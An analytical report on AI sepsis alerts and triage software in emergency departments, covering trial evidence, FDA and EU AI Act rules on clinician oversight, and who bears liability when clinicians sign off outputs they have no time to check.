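The most favorable ED trial used Epic's much-criticized first model. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues describe how, at MetroHealth in Cleveland in 2019, the treating clinician and a pharmacist received the model's alerts for a randomly chosen half of the patients, while alerts for the other half were silenced. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a median time from arrival to antibiotics of 2.3 hours for the 285 patients with live alerts and 3.0 hours for the 313 without. Hospital Healthcare Europe adds that patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). Neither deaths nor length of stay differed significantly.

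So an inaccurate model can still speed up treatment. The pharmacist may have made the difference, since she can prepare the antibiotic and call the physician, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no group in which only the clinician received the alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand that also found faster treatment in an ED. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it.

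A trial in four pediatric EDs found no such gain. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups switch from usual care to the new tool at different, randomly chosen times until all have it. The software was meant to identify children likely to go into shock before they did. It issued few alerts, and clinicians found it valuable and unobtrusive. The departments were still using it six months after the trial.

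Among 1,331 children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% with the tool and 38.9% without it received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspicion. The adjusted odds ratio for timely treatment was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.88. Given the 38.9% rate without the tool, that interval corresponds to a rate between 28% and 54% with it, so the tool could still have an important benefit or harm. There was also no detectable difference in how many children went into shock.

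The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit, because the hour began when somebody suspected sepsis. If an alert made a physician suspect it at two o'clock instead of three, the hour would have started earlier, and the child could have received antibiotics an hour sooner without any change in the main result.

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) reports a trial at Massachusetts General Hospital of reminders for patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. The hospital had used a pop-up since 2017, but physicians who answered it then had to keep track of the sepsis bundle themselves. In the trial, software watched for missing steps and, in alternate weeks only, paged the responsible clinician when a deadline was less than an hour away. Care was late enough to need a reminder for about 42% of the 3,269 ED patients and inpatients.

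Clinicians ordered the full bundle on time for 29.6% of these patients in weeks with pages and 21.1% in weeks without (difference 8.5 points, 95% confidence interval 3.9 to 13.1). Staff delivered it on time for 22.7% in weeks with pages and 17.1% in weeks without, or about one additional patient for every 18 who were due a reminder.

Death rates were nearly the same (8.4% and 8.3%), but the trial had no realistic chance of showing a difference. Even if completing the bundle on time halved a patient's risk of death, doing so for 5.6 more patients in every 100 would prevent about one death per 430 patients. Cultures from more than two-thirds of the patients grew nothing, and clinicians stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third. Many of these patients probably had no bacterial infection, although a clinician had thought sepsis possible in every case, and better software can't remove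 that uncertainty in the early hours.

SCREEN is the only trial here that found fewer deaths, and it took place on hospital wards, not in EDs. It covered 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. A qSOFA-based alert went to the bedside nurse, charge nurse and medical team, and the bedside nurse and physician had to acknowledge it, according to *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order.

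Critical Care Reviews reports mortality of 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The results differ because every ward started without alerts and ended with them, so patients with visible alerts came later on average, when conditions were worse. For example, more of them had COVID-19 on admission (11.8% against 5.2%). Adjusting is right in principle, but the benefit appears only after the adjustment.

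If the adjusted estimate is right, the alerts prevented about 140 deaths among the 4,299 patients they reached, or one for every 30 patients. Treatment changed rather little for such a large effect. About 8 more in every 100 of these patients received fluids within 12 hours, and 4 more had a lactate test.

The trial also found signs of harm. With the alerts, the odds of starting kidney replacement therapy were 20% higher and the odds of a *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher. New infections with resistant bacteria, however, became less common. SCREEN is a reason to take sepsis alerts seriously, but a hospital would be unwise to expect the same benefit in its ED.

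A large academic health system in Minnesota attached a short lesson on sepsis care to an alert for nurses. *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025) reports that the alert appeared more than 30,000 times during a stepped-wedge trial, but staff viewed the lesson only 30 times. Antibiotic delays did not fall. Because so few staff saw the lesson, the trial could not show whether it was effective.

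None of these trials shows who should receive an alert, which SEPTIC was designed to find out. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes a trial of 25,668 ED patients who met the SIRS criteria. The trial randomly assigned each patient to have alerts sent to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both, or neither. Researchers can therefore use every patient to test both the nurse alert and the prescriber alert, and can also see whether sending both adds anything. The alerts excluded patients already being treated for sepsis.

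Columbia lists the trial as completed, along with a second trial of 12,284 inpatients, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*. No results from either trial had appeared by early December 2026. When they do, they should provide the best evidence yet on time to treatment.

### Alerts that staff answer and alerts that help

The table puts the alerts side by side. A dash means that the study did not report a usable figure.

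| Alert and setting | How often it appeared | Positive predictive value | Clinicians' response | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Houston EDs | 4.9% of visits | 7.6% within six hours | – | – |
| Epic version 1, Cleveland ED (randomized) | – | – | Antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner | More days out of the hospital, no clear difference in deaths |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | – | 13% to 26% | – | – |
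| TREWS, five hospitals | 6.7% of visits | 25% | 89% evaluated | Mortality 18.7% lower after prompt confirmation (not randomized) |
| COMPOSER, two EDs | 235 a month | 23% to 25% | 94% answered | Mortality 17% lower than expected (before and after) |
| COMPOSER with language model, two EDs | 247 a month | 53% to 58% | 18% to 22% answered "no infection suspected" | – |
| Pediatric alert, four EDs (randomized) | Rarely | – | Staff found it valuable | No detectable difference in shock |
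| Reminder pages, one hospital (alternate weeks) | 42% of suspected cases | – | Full bundle ordered for 29.6% against 21.1% | No difference in deaths |
| SCREEN, hospital wards (randomized) | 15% of patients | – | 72% to 73% acknowledged | Deaths 15% lower after adjustment, unadjusted rates similar |
| Minnesota lesson (randomized) | Over 30,000 times | – | 30 views | – |

High response rates say little about benefit because an alert can help only if several other things are also true. The patient must have sepsis, nobody may have started treatment yet, the alert must bring treatment forward, and the earlier treatment must change what happens to the patient. As a formula,

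*patients helped per alert = p × u × r × b*

where *p* is the share of alerts that are correct, *u* is the share of those patients who are still untreated, *r* is the share of untreated patients whom staff then treat sooner, and *b* is the share who do better as a result. An acknowledgment rate doesn't measure any of the four, although *r* will be low if nobody reads the alert.

TREWS supplies real numbers for the first two. Of every 100 patients it flagged, clinicians evaluated 89. Only 25 had sepsis, and for 12 of those nobody had ordered antibiotics before the alert but the patient received them within the following day. Clinicians evaluated 10 of these 12 within three hours. A response rate of 89% therefore came with a chance to speed up antibiotics for roughly one flagged patient in ten. (This leaves out patients with sepsis who went more than a day without antibiotics, and they may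 have needed the alert most.)

If staff treat half of the 12 sooner because of the alert, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those patients, 1,000 alerts would save three lives. Both proportions are guesses. Checking 1,000 alerts at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours, so even an alert that is usually wrong could be an excellent use of staff time. The calculation leaves out the harm from unnecessary antibiotics, and the conclusion fails if *b* is close to zero, which no ED trial has yet ruled out.

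The same reasoning suggests which changes are worth making. A language model that reads the notes can raise *p*. Suppressing the alert once someone has ordered antibiotics raises *u* and has almost no drawback. SEPTIC did this for prescribers whose patients already had treatment ordered. To raise *r*, the alert should reach someone who can carry out a particular missing step, as the pages in Boston and probably the pharmacist alerts in Cleveland did. Nurses in Minnesota instead received a lesson, which did not help the patient they were treating.

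The step can happen after the visit. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomized groups of ED physicians to receive prompt feedback on how they had treated their own sepsis patients, based on a language model's reading of the charts. Clairyon, which makes the software, reports that 82.9% of care met the bundle standard with feedback and 70.1% without it. That difference is larger than any alert here achieved on the bundle, and the feedback didn't interrupt anyone in the middle of a case. It is unknown whether more patients survived.

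## What regulators require, and who is responsible when review fails

American regulators treat sepsis alerts as medical devices, partly because the clinicians who receive them have too little time to check them. European law will require human oversight of emergency triage software but does not specify how much checking is enough. Neither the American rules nor the European law settles who is to blame when a clinician approves an output she had no time to examine.

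### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
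2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional but does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they tested it, and what information is missing for the patient, so that clinicians can review its recommendations independently. But the agency considers software for critical, time-sensitive tasks unable to meet the independent-review criterion, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias in urgent situations.

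The law firm Covington points out that the FDA's 2022 guidance excluded time-critical software under the criterion about recommendations, and that critics found no such limit in the statute. The 2026 version moved the exclusion to the criterion about independent review. This changed little in practice, but it tied the rule to what a clinician can check.

Software that fails the criteria counts as a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Failing does not make the software illegal or oblige anyone to review its outputs more closely. In effect, the agency examines the software before sale because the clinician can't examine its advice at the bedside. That is a reasonable substitute for some purposes, but it can't find a mistake in an individual patient's record.

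Enforcement has also lagged behind the guidance. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a May 2026 company announcement published by Health IT Outcomes, describes the clearance as the first of its kind. If that is correct, hospitals had been using other continuously updated sepsis models, including Epic's, for years without FDA clearance.

The table applies the guidance to the six outputs in Marian's case. The FDA gives examples that match the sepsis warning, the scan flag and the drug warning. The other three entries are interpretations.

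| Output | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Device | It alerts staff to a life-threatening condition |
| Flag on the head scan | Device | It analyzes an image, whether or not the case is urgent |
| Drug-interaction warning | Exempt, if the physician can review its basis | The FDA lists such warnings among exempt functions |
| Proposed triage level | Probably a device | Staff have to act on it within minutes |
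| List of diagnoses | Unclear | The FDA accepts lists based on symptoms and test results, but not for time-critical decisions |
| Draft note | Unclear | The FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative support |

### What "time-critical" leaves unclear

The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington notes, so developers have to infer its meaning from examples. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a treatment pathway can be exempt for chronic back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury. Software that suggests intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood results is exempt, while software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for deterioration is a device.

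These examples are based on the urgency of the patient's condition, which is only loosely related to how much time the physician has to check. A physician who learns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours could easily find 90 seconds to look at the data. The drug-interaction warning is exempt, but the physician who receives it may have four other prompts open and a patient arriving by ambulance.

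There are really two limits. A check has to fit before the deadline for the decision, and all the checks together have to fit into the clinician's spare time:

*t ≤ D* and *n × t ≤ S*

The FDA's examples deal with the time available before a decision. For the physician with 216 outputs, checking them all would have taken longer than the spare time in her shift, even if every decision could have waited until the end of it. Each program might qualify for the exemption separately because one recommendation is easy to review, even though nobody could review the recommendations of all the programs together.

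Under the guidance, whether a program is a device also depends on what the developer intends, not on how busy the buyer is. A diagnosis program meant for unhurried clinic visits does not obviously become a device when an emergency physician uses it during a resuscitation. Covington adds that the guidance does not address chatbots for clinicians or other generative AI.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as a basis for comment, not policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering a two-axis risk scale based on how much the software does by itself and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Software under continuous clinician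 supervision would be treated differently from software that acts alone. If supervised software gets lighter rules, developers will have a reason to promise supervision that an emergency department can't supply. The FDA could guard against this by asking for evidence of how long supervision takes and how many errors it catches.

The paper's other main idea relies less on the clinician. Developers would first test a device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions, perhaps by running it alongside normal care without using its output to treat patients.

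Hospitals that build their own software, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch, pose a further difficulty for regulators. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to regulate AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, but under different rules from commercial devices.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

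The main requirements of the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for triaging emergency patients (Annex III, point 5(d)). Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

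Article 14 does not require anyone to approve every triage level. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters could have written a similar rule for triage but did not. A hospital that only studied monthly averages would still probably fall short, because somebody must be able to reverse a particular patient's triage level.

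These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

The later date may matter more for EDs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place triage software under Annex I if it is a medical device and meets certain other conditions. Point 5(d) covers the rest, and the Commission's ED example is software that prioritizes patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool like TriageGO, which estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care from vital signs and medical problems, would probably count as a medical device. If so, the December 2027 date might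 apply mainly to simpler programs that sort a waiting list.

| Triage software | Oversight duties begin |
|---|---|
| Covered only by point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| A medical device covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| In use before the relevant date, with no significant design change afterward | No date, unless it is for public authorities |
| In use before the relevant date, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

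A private hospital that installs triage software in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without these duties as long as the design stays essentially the same. Public hospitals may have until 2030 to comply, if they count as public authorities. The new regulation also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 14, for products such as medical devices if the rules for those products give equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where this applies.

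In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician has time to review its recommendations. The draft European guidelines, however, keep triage software in the high-risk category even when a clinician is involved, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with the category. The European Commission gives the example of software that warns a call-taker that a waiting emergency call may be life-threatening, which is high-risk even though the call-taker decides which call to answer first.

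Software can still be exempt if its task is narrow or preparatory, such as showing rescuers where casualties are and how warm they are, without ranking them. Programs that estimate healing times to help a hospital manage its beds fall outside point 5(d) altogether. The admission predictions at Mount Sinai, which would help plan beds, might also fall outside it, but they would almost certainly be covered if a hospital used them to decide whom to see first.

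The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not final. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The final version will not be binding, according to the draft, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements are still to come.

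Technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, counts one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another postponement if the remaining standards are late, because the new dates are fixed. A hospital preparing for 2027 must therefore provide effective oversight with little official guidance on what counts as effective.

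### Whether approving every output is oversight

Many hospital policies fill that gap by having a clinician sign off each output. A *Lancet* article by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, which HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarizes, argues that such oversight often shrinks to cursory approval and becomes symbolic. Its authors blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. The argument against routine sign-off in emergency work can be put in four steps:

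1. Reviewing an output is oversight only if the reviewer can detect an error and change it.
2. Detecting an error takes time.
3. Clinicians doing time-critical work do not have that time.
4. Approving each output in time-critical work is therefore not oversight.

Reviewers generally need to be able to detect and correct errors. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets out similar conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. But some oversight works without anyone detecting an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes "handover", where a person takes over because the software has failed or reached the limit of its competence. For example, a nurse provides useful oversight when she assesses a patient for whom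 COMPOSER has declined to make a prediction.

The ability to change errors may also be too low a standard. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform clinicians using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. A reviewer who worsens more answers than she fixes, as the physicians overseeing g-AMIE seem to have done with diagnoses, meets this standard but leaves patients worse off. Gaube and colleagues avoid this problem by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

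A reviewer who has already formed her own view, as a triage nurse often has, can detect an error quickly. Errors that require a search take longer to detect, though hospitals can make some of those searches much shorter.

Many individual physicians lack the time to check automated decisions, but not every department does. Sepsis alerts are time-critical by the FDA's standard, yet at Duke a nurse could read the chart and phone the physician because the treatment target was three hours. There would not be time for this check if a patient were bleeding heavily.

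The conclusion is therefore too broad, although a narrower one follows from arithmetic alone. If a clinician must approve every output, then

*approvals without a proper check ≥ number of outputs − review capacity*

A physician who approves all 216 outputs in a shift but can properly check only ten will approve at least 206 without a proper check, however conscientious she is. Those 206 signatures are poor evidence of oversight, though her ten real checks may still be useful.

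Requiring a signature can make physicians more careful when they have time to check. Responsibility led the physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study to check whole reports, but they had time to do so. In an ED, the main effect of having to sign everything may be to spread the same few minutes over more items. If the requirement leads the physician to glance at all 216 outputs instead of examining ten, she could find fewer errors.

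### Overseeing the system

People can also oversee software without examining each output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor results over many cases and change the software or how staff use it. They add compliance oversight, in which someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

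One example is software that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices false positives and false negatives and corrects the reports. A safety officer looks for patterns in these errors across many scans and considers how much over- or under-treatment they could cause. If the software performs poorly for some patients, a governance committee can limit its use to the others, or the clinical lead can suspend it and notify the vendor. The people making these decisions do so without the time pressure of treating an emergency patient.

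An emergency department might monitor automated decisions through random audits and records of corrections and patient outcomes. Monitoring lets staff fix the cause of errors instead of correcting each one, and changing a single setting can prevent hundreds. It also relies less on individual clinicians staying vigilant.

The weakness, as with any later audit, is delay. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5% in a department with 2,400 outputs a day, staff will receive 96 extra errors every day until somebody notices and acts, for a total of 672 if that takes a week.

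A hospital may also have the power to switch software off but be unable to use it safely. At any hour, someone on duty must have permission to switch it off, know what would justify doing so, and be able to run the department without it. If nurses have stopped choosing triage levels themselves, or the old procedure requires two more nurses, suspending the tool may be more dangerous than leaving it on. A hospital could find out whether it can manage without the tool by rehearsing a shutdown, as many already do for electronic record failures.

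Because of these limits, systemic oversight can only complement checks on individual outputs, but the limits do not justify having staff sign off on every output. Systemic oversight is also consistent with Article 14, which requires that people be able to reverse an output and stop the system but does not require them to inspect every output.

The law professor Nicholson Price would go further. He proposes that regulators test medical AI as an independent tool, with minimal clinician oversight, and that experts spot-check it after release, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Such software could also serve places with few clinicians. The advantage for an ED is that developers could no longer rely on clinicians who have no time to review the software's output. But the software would then have to be safe enough without their review, and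 no ED trial of the tools discussed so far has tested that.

### The case that sign-off shifts responsibility to doctors

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) reports that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The paper argues that this usual approach moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The approach assumes that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can both care for patients and reliably catch errors in complex software.

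In their example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify and document her decision, and she may be liable if the software was right.

This can distort a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 100 such flags are correct, a missed cancer does ten units of harm and an unnecessary biopsy does one. Overriding every flag causes 50 units of harm and accepting every flag causes 95, so patients are better off if the specialist overrides. But overriding exposes her to five possible lawsuits over missed cancers, while few patients sue over a biopsy that finds no cancer, so if she is worried about liability she will order the biopsies.

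Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the system and the organizations behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using.

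The physician who signs Marian's note fits the description well. She did not choose the scribe program, set its error rate or decide how many patients she would see, but she signed the note with the false line in it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Still, an operator in a crumple zone may also have made a real mistake, and Elish's cases show that blame can be misplaced, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

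### Liability for following or overriding AI

In American malpractice law, the central question is usually whether the physician gave the care a reasonable colleague would have given. A physician who follows incorrect software has no defense if a reasonable physician would have seen the error, though overriding the software is not negligent merely because the software was right. Few court decisions deal with clinical AI, so much of the research relies on members of the public judging invented cases.

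In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favorably if they accepted it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favor physicians who rejected it and gave standard care.

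Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). Participants sided with the patient more often if the AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect.

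These results are only a rough guide, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Still, the results suggest that an overridden warning looks bad in hindsight. That is a serious problem in an ED, where most overrides may be right, as they were in Park and colleagues' sample. A lawyer could show a jury only the alert that mattered and leave out the earlier false alerts that had taught the physician to distrust it. Hospitals could reduce this risk by recording how often each type of alert is wrong.

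Patients can also sue hospitals and developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a patient seek compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but the patient generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. One wrong line in a note may not be enough to prove a defect if the software is accurate overall. The developer will probably also argue that the physician should have caught the error, which again raises the question of whether she had time to check.

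### The case for keeping the clinician responsible

Most current frameworks call for a clinician to supervise and sign off AI outputs, according to Medical Protection, an organization that defends doctors in legal disputes. This makes sense because the clinician can examine the patient, ask questions the software does not cover, and notice when an output makes no sense. A patient also needs somebody who can explain the decision and correct it, which is hard for a developer who has never met her. And if clinicians could blame the software for every error, some would stop looking at the output even when they had time.

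These are strong reasons to hold the physician responsible for what she knew and could have done, but much weaker reasons to hold her responsible for how well the software performs. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) argues that regulators and hospitals leave a large part of AI governance to the individual clinician, who is poorly prepared for it. Regulators and hospitals can test a program on thousands of patients, whereas a physician encounters its mistakes one at a time and often never learns of them.

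A fairer rule would assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the error with reasonable effort and expense. The table applies this rule to different ways Marian's false warfarin entry might have gone uncorrected.

| What happened | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the scribe program often garbled drug histories and did not tell the hospital | Developer |
| The hospital required physicians to sign every note but left them no time to check | Hospital |
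| Audits found repeated drug errors and managers kept the program running | Hospital |
| The screen showed a recent warfarin prescription beside the false line, and the physician saw the conflict and signed anyway | Physician |
| The physician had time to ask Marian about her medications and chose not to | Physician |

Real cases will be less clear-cut. The physician may have had a spare minute but used it to comfort a frightened patient, or the hospital may have bought the program because staff asked for it. Dividing responsibility can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. A hospital that relieves its physicians of checking everything therefore has to name the person who monitors the software and give that person the time and authority to stop it.
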